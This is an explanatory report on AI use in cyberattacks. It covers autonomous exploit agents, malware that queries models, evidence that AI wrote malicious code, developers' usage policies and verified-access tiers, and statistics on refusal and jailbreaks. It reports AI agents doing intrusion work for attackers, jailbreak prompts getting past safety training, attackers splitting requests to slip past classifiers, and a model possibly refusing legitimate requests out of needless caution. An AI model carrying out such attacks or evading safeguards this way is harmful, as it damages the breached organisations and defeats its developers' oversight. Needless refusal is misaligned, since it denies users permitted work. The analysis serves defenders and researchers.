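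Press accounts differ on whether AI was used for the initial break-in. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attackers also used AI agents for that step. In SiliconANGLE's version, the attacker got in before building the agents. Only ITPro's version would count as an example of AI breaking into a defended organisation.

The ITPro article's headline comes from John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, who said the group could now assume that all attackers use AI in some capacity. This is a sensible assumption for a defender, but it does not show that every attacker uses AI.

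#### An attack without a human in the loop

In the same September report, Google said it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. A suspected Chinese espionage group had tried to design one with Gemini, without success. But in November, Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

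The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. It held a system of several agents, which Google named exploit_agent, connected to leading commercial models and models running locally. Markovic (2026) explains in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the system studied newly released fixes for popular web software, worked out what they repaired, then wrote exploits and ran them. The server also held stolen data, which suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

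Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, presents this as an attack with no human involved at any stage. The sentence he quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting flaws. The server also contained scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and keeping access to compromised websites, but neither Otto nor Markovic attributes these steps to the agents. Neither says how many victims there were or establishes that the agents obtained the stolen data. A note in the system's settings calls it a "pilot", which suggests its owners were still testing it.

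The description of the hackers also goes about as far as the evidence allows. It relies on comments written in Russian, and Google named neither a group nor a state. Comments can reveal a programmer's language but not their employer, and anyone can plant misleading ones.

The contrast between September and November may partly reflect luck. The September report covered the second quarter, and attackers may well have made progress after that. But Google learned about exploit_agent because somebody failed to secure a server. If a more careful group had run a similar system in the spring, Google might have missed it and truthfully reported that it had seen none.

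#### What else supports the trend

Google also saw attackers use open-source agent frameworks intended for authorised security testing. The FBI issued an alert about one of these, ARTEX, on 13 November. Markovic reports that the bureau warned that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. The FBI is separate from Google, so its alert is independent evidence that attackers have adopted agents, but it doesn't confirm Google's account of exploit_agent, which is a different system.

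Google says the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection. Many exploits written by AI also fail. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the makers of PHP, a language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

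Google's count of exploited zero-days is harder to interpret. Attackers exploited 22 in August 2026, compared with about 11 per month earlier that year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the count doesn't show how anyone found the flaws, and one unusually high month isn't enough to establish a trend.

### Counting the incidents

Individual cases cannot show how common AI-assisted attacks are, so a full count would be valuable. The largest list described here, *AI Hacking Incidents*, had 289 entries on 17 November 2026. It was compiled by Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI. He says in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) that he built the site over a few weeks and that it certainly omits some cases and gets others wrong. A week later, the security expert Bruce Schneier linked to the list in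 *Tracking Incidents of Hacking Using AI Tools* (Schneier, 2026) but did not assess it.

Each entry is one operation, graded by the strength of the evidence that AI played a part:

| Grade | Entries | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The AI provider, victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used, and has evidence such as usage records or recovered prompts |
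| Strong | 110 | A credible security company or agency infers it from traces such as the style of the code |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim |

The tracker can grade an entry "confirmed" on the basis of a developer's statement about its own users, without any independent check. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, so even if all 57 were graded confirmed, at least 89 confirmed entries would lack a second independent publisher. Readers need the grade to tell who saw what, and the publisher count to get some idea of who else confirms it.

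The grades also show only how certain it is that AI was used, not how much it mattered. A case in which a chatbot corrected the grammar of a phishing message could be graded "confirmed", while one in which AI agents ran an entire break-in might be graded only "suspected".

#### Whether AI is doing more of the work

The tracker separately records how much of each attack AI carried out:

| Year | Entries | AI did attack work | Share |
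|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

"Attack work" includes the 25 cases in which AI ran on its own and the 67 in which it was semi-autonomous. In the other 197, it assisted a human.

Besides hacking in the usual sense, the entries include deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate a person's face or voice to obtain money or access. All five entries for 2023 and at least ten of the 27 for 2024 involve faked faces or voices. The tracker classifies these cases as AI assisting a human, which lowers the share of attack work in the early years. If publishers shifted from covering deepfakes to covering hacking agents in 2026, the share would have risen even if hackers' behavior had not changed.

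*AI Hacking Incidents* warns that it counts only published reports, so it omits attacks nobody wrote about. Reporting has changed along with the attacks. AI companies now publish long reports on misuse, and the subject gets more attention. The list was also built in late 2026, when recent cases were easier to find than old ones. All three factors would make the count rise over time.

Even so, the rise from 13 cases to 79 is too large to dismiss. It agrees with what Anthropic and Google each found, although the tracker isn't fully independent of them because it also draws on reports like theirs. The figures make it likely that attackers handed more work to AI in 2026, but they don't show that AI now does the work in 45% of AI-assisted attacks, let alone 45% of all attacks.

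In a companion index, Miessler found 154 open-source harnesses for offensive work. Only 14 had turned up in real attacks, by 26 groups, and seven had links to confirmed breaches. The other 140 may have served only legitimate testers, or attackers may have used them without anyone noticing.

### What AI companies know and what they want

An AI company's records are the best evidence of how an attacker divided the work with its model. Anthropic's records, for example, allowed it to report that people in GTG-20006 stepped in mainly to refine workflows.

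The company also has a commercial interest in how its report sounds. Reporting a thwarted spy ring shows vigilance, and a dramatic account of AI's abilities can advertise the product. Anthropic ended its November 2025 report by arguing that the abilities attackers had abused also make Claude crucial for defence. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), published on the same day as the exploit_agent findings, promotes a Gemini-based defence product. These motives are a reason to trust specific observations, such as a number of accounts or a record of stolen files, more than words like "unprecedented" or "first", though they are not evidence that the findings are wrong.

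Companies also have reasons not to report misuse, since such reports embarrass them, attract regulators and give critics material. A company's admission that its model helped to steal government data is therefore more credible than its praise for its own safeguards. Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and points to their safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, but the statement covers only activity that Anthropic detected.

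A company sees only the use of its own service, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have reconstructed the whole operation against the 14 companies, in which the attacker used both Claude Code and Codex. If a group plans an attack with one company's model and carries it out with another's, each company may see only part of it and misjudge how much of the work people did. Anthropic acknowledged in November 2025 that it could see only the use of Claude. It still thought its case "likely" reflected how attackers use other leading models, though it had no direct evidence for that.

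The exploit_agent system used some locally run models. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of installing open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which would keep its prompts out of view of commercial AI providers. In such cases, investigators have to work from whatever the attackers leave on the machines.

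## Identifying malicious code made with AI

What attackers leave on a machine is often a piece of code, and "AI malware" can mean three different things:

- A model helped someone write the code. The finished program runs without AI, like any other.
- The program calls a model while it runs, for example to ask which command to execute next. It can, in principle, adapt to whatever machine it reaches.
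- The code exploits a new vulnerability that a model helped someone find. A person may still have written the exploit.

A piece of code can fit more than one description, but each description requires its own evidence. For example, proof that a model wrote an exploit does not prove that the model also found the flaw.

### Provider records, embedded calls and style

The AI company's own records are again the best evidence. In November 2025 Google described how TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group, asked Gemini for help with a script that carried out remote commands. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, so Google could link the conversation to real infrastructure and disrupt the campaign. Without such a link, a company's record, like the logs that Cisco Talos collected, proves that a model produced code but not that the attacker used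 it.

A call to an AI model inside the program is almost as strong a form of evidence. Investigators can often read the AI service's address and the text of the request in the code, which shows that the author meant the program to use AI. They can't tell from this whether the call ever worked on a victim's machine, or whether a model wrote the rest of the program.

Files on an attacker's server can also be direct evidence of AI use. According to CyberInsider, Google found an exposed server running a reconnaissance system called Recon, with files of instructions and background knowledge for AI agents. The system later organised more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including login details for cloud and AI services.

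Traces of a particular AI product are weaker evidence but still useful. COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange, used a software component associated with Lovable and loaded images from Lovable's site. Lovable is a service that builds websites from written descriptions. In February 2026 Google concluded that AI tools had probably sped up the kit's construction. The software component makes it less likely that someone used Lovable only to host the images.

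Coding style is the weakest evidence that malicious code was made with AI, but it is often the only evidence available to an investigator who has just the file.

### Why style alone is weak evidence

Models tend to comment on every step of their code, handle errors that will never occur and add tidy progress messages. They learned these habits from code that people wrote, and careful programmers, tutorial authors and anyone who copies from them produce similar code.

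How much a trait reveals also depends on how common AI-written code already is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of AI-written attack scripts have a certain trait and 10% of human-written ones do. If AI wrote a share *p* of all such scripts, the chance that it wrote a given script with the trait is

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

If AI wrote half of all the scripts, a script with this trait has about an 89% chance of being AI-written. If AI wrote a tenth, the chance is about 47%. A second trait that was equally common and independent of the first would raise the 47% to about 88%. But traits such as long comments and elaborate error handling tend to occur together in human code too, so an investigator who counts them separately will be overconfident.

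Some traces are more informative because they look like leftovers from a conversation with a model. In May 2026, Google reported that CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations in activity linked to Russia, contained comments explaining that certain blocks of code were not used. The attacker had probably asked a model for harmless filler to disguise the malicious code, and left the model's explanations in. A person trying to hide malicious code would be unlikely to label the filler as unused. For LONGSTREAM, another program from the same activity, Google relied more on the amount of filler, which included 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting. This evidence is weaker because a programmer could produce repetitive filler with a simple script.

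Attackers can also delete comments, so a model may still have written a file without these traces. The cases investigators recognise by style therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers. Google's chief analyst assumes that all attackers now use AI. Defenders who share that assumption learn little from finding AI's style in a script.

### What Google found between November 2025 and May 2026

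Google's reports over these months describe both programs that call a model and an exploit that a model probably helped to create:

| Finding | Google's report | Basis for the AI claim | Seen in real attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | November 2025 | Calls to Gemini in the code | No, still in development or testing |
| PROMPTSTEAL | November 2025 | Calls to an open-weight model in the code | Yes, against Ukraine |
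| HONESTCUE | February 2026 | Calls to Gemini in the code | None confirmed; probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | May 2026 | Calls to Gemini in the code | No confirmed victims |
| Zero-day exploit | May 2026 | Structure and content of the code; "high confidence" | Planned, possibly stopped in time |

#### Malware that calls a model

In November 2025 Google listed five malware families with new AI features. It had observed three of them in operations and classed the other two as experimental. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, carries text meant to mislead AI-based security tools but doesn't use AI to attack. The other two used in operations were PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT. QUIETVAULT stole login tokens for software developers' accounts and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets.

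PROMPTSTEAL is the best-supported case. APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used it against Ukraine in June 2025, and it was the first malware Google had seen query a model in a live operation. It queried a version of Qwen, an open-weight model available through Hugging Face, for commands to collect documents and system information, then ran them unchecked. Ukraine's computer emergency response team also reported the malware, under the name LAMEHUG, so the case does not depend on Google alone. The malware probably used stolen access tokens, so the provider's account records could point to the wrong person.

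PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK were experimental programs, and neither is evidence of an attack. PROMPTFLUX could ask Gemini to rewrite its code, but in at least some samples its author had disabled the function that would have installed the new version. Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. PROMPTLOCK was proof-of-concept ransomware that used a model to generate its code. The Slovak security company ESET (2026), which discovered it, calls it "the first known case of AI-driven ransomware". Readers could easily mistake that description for a report of victims.

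HONESTCUE, malware that Google first saw in September 2025, sends Gemini requests for code that downloads and starts a second piece of malware. Google saw many slightly different samples, all submitted by one user to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. It concluded that one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea. The requests looked harmless to anyone who did not know what the rest of the program did, so a provider might have a record of every request and not recognise any of them as part of an attack.

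In February 2026, ESET announced that it had discovered PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones. Its main purpose, letting an attacker see and control the phone remotely, is conventional. It uses Gemini for one supporting task, working out where to tap on different phones to keep the malicious app open. ESET had not seen the malware on its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept. But PROMPTSPY had its own distribution website and imitated a bank, apparently to reach users in Argentina, so somebody had at least prepared to use it on real people.

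Google's analysis in May gave AI a larger role in PROMPTSPY than ESET had. ESET had reported that the request to Gemini was fixed in the code. Google found that the program added a separately supplied goal to the fixed text, and inferred that its author had designed it for a wider range of tasks. Google presented PROMPTSPY as a sign of a shift towards autonomous attacks. Its finding supports the claim that the program could perform other tasks, but Google gave no example of an attacker using it that way.

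#### The AI-assisted zero-day

In the same May report, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminal groups planned to use it against many targets. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. An attacker still needed a valid username and password.

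Google did not think the attackers had used Gemini, so it had no records of their work with a model. It concluded with "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, based on the code's textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and made-up severity score for the flaw.

The evidence that a model wrote the script is much stronger than the evidence that a model found the flaw. The script's invented score is the kind of error models make, and an attacker has little reason to add one. But a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. The evidence for AI discovery is the type of flaw. The developer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and conventional scanning tools would not have flagged the code because they search mainly for crashes and known dangerous patterns. Google argues that models are good at noticing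 such contradictions, but experienced human reviewers are too, so AI discovery is plausible but not established. Records from another AI company could settle the question.

Google told the software's maker about the flaw and wrote that its intervention "may have prevented" the exploit's use. The Next Web stated as fact that Google had prevented the attack. It also concluded that criminals were using AI to find such flaws "at scale", which a single planned operation doesn't support.

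### The Huntress case

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes how the security company used a victim's Windows logs to reconstruct an attacker's script from an intrusion on 3 June 2026. The script mapped the victim's Active Directory, the system that manages users and computers on many company networks. It listed users, computers, groups and connections to other domains, then compressed the results into a single file.

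Huntress called the script "undeniably" AI-generated because of several traces:

- The title described the script as "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", as if someone had repeatedly pasted error messages into a chatbot until the code ran.
- An example server name was still in place where the attacker should have entered a real one.
- The script had five ways of finding the network's main server, where a person would normally write one or two.
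- It printed coloured messages and built a polished web page summarising the stolen information, which a thief hardly needs.

Any one of these signs could appear in code written without AI, since people post "fully fixed" scripts on forums and others copy them without replacing the example names. Together they make a model the most likely author, especially since the web page seems to be of no use to the attacker. But "undeniably" is too strong without a chat log or provider record, and neither Huntress nor Google gives an error rate for judgements of this kind.

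The rest of the intrusion was ordinary. The attacker logged in with already compromised credentials, apparently through the company's remote-access service, and ran the script within minutes. About half an hour later, the attacker used a legitimate file-transfer program that criminals often use to steal data, then a well-known tool for finding shared folders. Huntress said that "AI isn't changing the game by any means during this incident".

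The script mapped the network, which free tools such as BloodHound already do. Security software often recognises those tools by their digital fingerprints, but it could not have recognised a new script that way. That may have helped the attacker, but avoiding detection doesn't seem to have been a consistent aim, because the attacker also ran a familiar tool in the same intrusion. Huntress ends by describing AI-written tools as "highly capable, evasive", although it had called this script noisy and found no attempt to hide its functions. It also suggests that AI makes such attacks faster. A ready-made tool would have been just as quick to run, so any time saved in this case was in preparation, which Huntress could not observe.

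### New, better or only cheaper

A competent programmer could have written most of this code. PROMPTSTEAL requested routine file-collection commands from a model, but its author could have put them directly into the program. Using a model may have made the malware less reliable, because it ran the answers unchecked. Google reported in February 2026 that it had not yet seen state-backed groups gain breakthrough capabilities from AI. According to CyberInsider's account of Google's September report, an agent-run theft of login details was important because of its speed and independence, and it involved no new technique.

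PROMPTSPY is more plausibly an improvement. Android malware that navigates by fixed screen positions can fail on a phone with a different layout, and ESET thinks a model could let such malware work on almost any device. PROMPTSPY has no known victims, so it is unclear how well this works in practice.

The zero-day is the clearest example of something new, because the exploit opened a path that defenders did not know about. Wider statistics also show change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they discover. In an article about the teams that test organisations' defences, Google also argues that less skilled attackers can now obtain zero-day exploits more easily. Its evidence is a rise in reports to bug bounty programmes, which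 pay people to disclose flaws. This is good evidence that more people can find flaws, but the people who report them for a reward are not the ones carrying out attacks.

Code that takes less effort to write can cause more harm even if it is no better. Blocking a malicious file by its fingerprint helps less if AI can quickly rework the file, as GTG-20006's agents did with a detected tool. Huntress therefore advises defenders to look for what a program does, since any script that maps a network has to query that network. Huntress sells this kind of monitoring, but its own case supports the advice because the victim's logs recorded the script even though it was unique.

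## What developers prohibit and how their safeguards test

A company that runs a model on its own servers can intervene when someone asks the model for help with an attack, whereas network monitoring catches the attack only after it has reached the network. The company can forbid the request, train the model to decline it, block the answer or close the account. Any of these measures can fail while the others work, so a refusal rate means little unless readers know which measures the test covered.

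### The written rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers hacking in more detail than its competitors' rules do. Without the system owner's authorisation, users may not look for or exploit vulnerabilities, access systems, bypass security controls, or build tools that compromise many systems automatically. The policy also bans making malware and carrying out denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Its fraud rules cover phishing, and a separate section covers attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water treatment.

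In most cases, what is allowed depends on permission. Users may do security research, run tests and develop tools if they own or operate the systems, have the owner's authorisation, or are working within an authorised bug bounty programme. They must also obey the law.

OpenAI addresses hacking in a single clause, which bans breaching other people's systems, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity." The clause doesn't list permitted security work, although the word "malicious" leaves room for it. OpenAI can also grant a partner an exception for a particular use.

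Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates phishing, malware or disruption of other people's services. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The policy doesn't mention the system owner's consent. A penetration tester who has that consent is clearly within Anthropic's rules, but depends on how Google and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI interpret theirs.

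Anthropic's rules require users to have the owner's authorisation, but none of these general policies requires proof of permission. Anthropic and OpenAI do ask for evidence when a user wants looser safeguards.

All three companies also forbid users from getting around their safeguards. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" as well, and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its prior authorisation. These rules let a company act against an attacker before any attack. They also mean outside researchers need permission to test how well the models refuse, which may be one reason so much of the evidence comes from the developers or from testers they invited.

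### Rules, refusals and enforcement

A usage policy sets rules for users but doesn't guarantee that the model will decline a prohibited request. Refusal training makes the model tend to decline such requests, but the model can still comply with a malicious request or refuse a legitimate one.

Enforcement comes later and is up to the company. Anthropic says it may warn users it suspects of a violation, limit their access, suspend them or close their accounts. Warnings are a recent addition, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict their accounts after repeated ones.

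Safeguards can block requests that a developer's policy allows and let through requests that it prohibits. An engineer who asks Claude for an exploit against her employer's server complies with Anthropic's policy if she has her employer's permission, but she may still be blocked. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The attacker who broke into 14 companies with Claude Code and Codex violated both developers' policies, yet the models did much of the technical work. Researchers therefore can't infer how many people broke the rules from a count of refusals, or how often the model refused from a count of bans, such as the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied.

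### From trained refusal to withheld release

Developers combine several safeguards in the hope that one will stop what another misses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes work ranging from writing policies and influencing training to enforcing the rules in real time. OpenAI has published more detail about how its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra work together.

OpenAI first trains the model to decline requests that its cyber policy disallows. Since GPT-5.5, this training has included simulated tasks in which the model works as an agent. These tasks matter because an agent can do harm through its actions even if its written replies look cautious. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a stricter version of the policy, which rules out most dual-use help. The company can switch this version on for accounts it considers high-risk.

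Classifiers, separate programs that sort content into categories, monitor the conversation while the model works. A fast one checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology and passes anything relevant to a slower model, which assesses what kind of threat the answer might support and can block the answer. Another type of classifier reads the numerical activity inside Astra as it generates text. If the pattern suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until a further check finishes.

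A classifier that looks at one conversation can still miss an attacker who splits the work into individually acceptable steps. OpenAI's threat analysis includes users who do this across sessions, accounts and products. To catch them, OpenAI monitors accounts for patterns, such as repeated attempts to link several exploits together. Accounts that cross a threshold get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then add monitoring, block more requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account. It calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because some of the users it flags will be defenders.

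Bans are also weak because people can open new accounts. Anthropic's policy forbids this, but someone who has already broken its rule against hacking is unlikely to comply. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude through access keys stolen from their victims, so closing those accounts would have cut off the victims too.

A developer can also delay a model or restrict who can use its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It planned to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers and then to a wider group of defenders.

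Developers cannot apply most of these measures to an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. They can still write the same prohibitions into the licence and train the model to refuse before releasing it, but the user can retrain it to weaken those refusals.

### Verified access

Many requests could come from either an attacker or a defender, so a developer who treats everyone alike must either help some attackers or obstruct some defenders. Verified access is meant to avoid this by checking who the user is. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked activities into two categories. "Prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, had little or no legitimate purpose and stayed blocked even for verified users. "High risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities, was blocked by default, but Anthropic could allow it for approved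 defenders.

In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of approval with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
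| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity, description of the work | Also proof of a genuine testing business or in-house team | Also authority to test such systems, and an account of what the lower tier blocks |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

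Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Testing companies can show a recognised accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw, and smaller firms can submit a redacted contract or test report. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. Every tier also prohibits requests with stated malicious intent, though this rule affects only people who disclose their purpose.

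This evidence shows who the applicants are and what work they do, but it is much weaker evidence that they have permission for a particular test. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, but the published requirements don't include a check by Anthropic on each target. A dishonest employee of a real security company could pass the identity check and then use Claude against a stranger's network.

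Anthropic requires data retention, with some exemptions, so that it can look for misuse after approval. It also requires applicants to secure their accounts, for example by replacing access keys at least every seven days. Otherwise, someone who stole a verified company's key would also get its looser safeguards.

An honest organisation can still fail to qualify. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists considerations beyond identity, such as whether someone could compel the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

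#### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers that loosen different safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. The refusals OpenAI had trained into the model remained. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Sol would therefore still decline some highly dual-use requests, such as penetration testing of live systems. OpenAI trained a separate model for this work, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often, and offered it through Daybreak Red.

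OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that most companies should start with Blue and that Red requires separate approval. Individuals aged 18 or older can apply for Blue. OpenAI considers their identity, the intended use, the risk and how much they could contribute to cybersecurity. Its checklist for individual applicants also covers hardware security keys, which are physical devices that make an account harder to steal.

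### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI sets the strength of its safeguards by what a model can do. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A High model "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can defeat hardened targets on its own.

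OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, the requirement also applies during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. Safeguards matter at that stage because a model can do damage before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

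OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August, it began applying stricter controls to Astra as soon as it could not rule out a Critical rating, without waiting for the final one. It isolated the model's test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the model's parameters. It also monitored Astra's reasoning for risky actions and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

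OpenAI may release a model that it rates Critical. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating and less than four weeks after its first warning. An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on safeguards, and the company's leadership decides whether they are sufficient. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the report behind that decision, partly because the full version could help attackers, so outsiders can't fully check how it applies "sufficiently", the most important word in the rule.

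OpenAI can also change the rule. On 18 August, while still assessing Astra, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the existing document dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the published definition to Astra and rated the model Critical.

The framework concerns severe harm, and most cybercrime is far less serious. For Astra, OpenAI considered scenarios such as an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. The theft of data from 14 companies would be much less severe than any of these. Safeguards could therefore meet the framework's standard and still let through much ordinary cybercrime.

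### Testing openly malicious and dual-use requests

The simplest test of refusal is a list of plainly malicious requests. Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one of Anthropic's tests. That result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% on similar requests. The larger limitation is that attackers seldom have to reveal their intent, so a model that refuses every openly malicious request can still help a criminal who asks for the same code without explaining why.

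Dual-use requests are harder to score because the right answer depends on who is asking. OpenAI measures how often its models complete security tasks with standard access and with Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker ("red-teaming") | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

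With Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. The same models succeed once OpenAI loosens the safeguards, so their low scores with standard access don't reflect a lack of skill.

System-level guardrails appear to block most exploit-writing requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. Blue removes these guardrails but leaves Sol's trained refusals in place, and completion of exploit-writing tasks rises from 5% to 90%. Sol's training would therefore provide little protection against these requests if attackers got around the guardrails.

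Trained refusal appears to have a much larger effect on OpenAI's Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which tests requests such as developing chains of exploits. Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Astra is the more capable model, so the difference must come mainly from which requests OpenAI trained each model to accept. A high score is a success for Daybreak Red, whose users are supposed to get such help, but would be a failure for a model that anyone can use.

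A refusal rate can also rise because a model has become needlessly cautious. OpenAI suspects that the good safety scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests. A model that refused everything would score 100% on any list of malicious requests, so a refusal rate is informative only alongside the same model's results on legitimate requests.

### OpenAI's jailbreak test

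Attackers whom a model refuses can try to disguise the request. To test for this, OpenAI had other models write prompts designed to get past the safety training of its earlier GPT models. It then measured how often each model refused to give unsafe help:

| Model | Refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
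| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

The width of the intervals implies that the cyber set contains roughly 350 prompts, about 30 of which succeeded against Astra. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

The choice of prompts probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on prompts meant to defeat earlier models, so its 59% result doesn't mean that it helped with 41% of ordinary malicious requests. Astra faced attacks designed for its predecessors, so attacks designed for Astra might succeed more often.

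A related problem is that a model can learn to recognise the style of the attacks it was trained on. To guard against this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to produce training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style, but the attacks still targeted older models.

The test also measures only the model, without classifiers or account monitoring. But in its announcement of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI describes the 91.5% simply as the share of requests the model refuses on its jailbreak evaluations. A reader could easily mistake this for the success rate of the whole system, which should be higher.

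#### What 91.5% means after eight attempts

An attacker can try more than once. Suppose that each attempt has a 91.5% chance of refusal, regardless of what happened in the others. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is then

1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51

or about 51%. Using the two ends of the confidence interval instead gives a range from about 37% to 63%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with its 59% refusal rate, the same calculation gives more than 98%. A refusal rate that sounds high can therefore leave a persistent attacker with even odds.

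The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful. If certain prompts nearly always work and the rest nearly never do, sending one prompt eight times is hardly better than sending it once, and the chance of success stays close to 8.5%. But an attacker who learns from refusals which wording to avoid may do better on later attempts, which could raise the chance above 51%. Repeated attempts also give OpenAI more opportunity to notice the attacker. If it flags the account after the third attempt and switches on the stricter policy, the remaining five are less likely to succeed.

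An attacker may also need more than one forbidden answer. With one try at each of three answers and an 8.5% chance of success per try, an attacker would get all three only about 0.06% of the time if the attempts were independent (0.085^3). This makes the safeguard look very strong, but independence is a doubtful assumption, because a model that has accepted a false story about permission may keep accepting it for the rest of the conversation. The chance of getting all three answers could then be close to the chance of getting the first.

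The same reasoning applies to adding a classifier that stops 90% of Astra's unsafe answers, regardless of the prompt. The chance of success on one attempt would fall from 8.5% to 0.85%, and the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts would fall to about 7%. The improvement would be much smaller if the disguised requests that get past the model also get past the classifier. OpenAI trains its models' refusals in biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together.

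### Long conversations and agents

OpenAI also measures repeated attempts directly, so it doesn't have to assume that attempts are independent. In its multi-turn test, the attacker is a model that can probe the defending model, read its answers and change its approach. The defending model passes a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help, so one unsafe answer in 50 attempts counts as a failure, as it might in real life.

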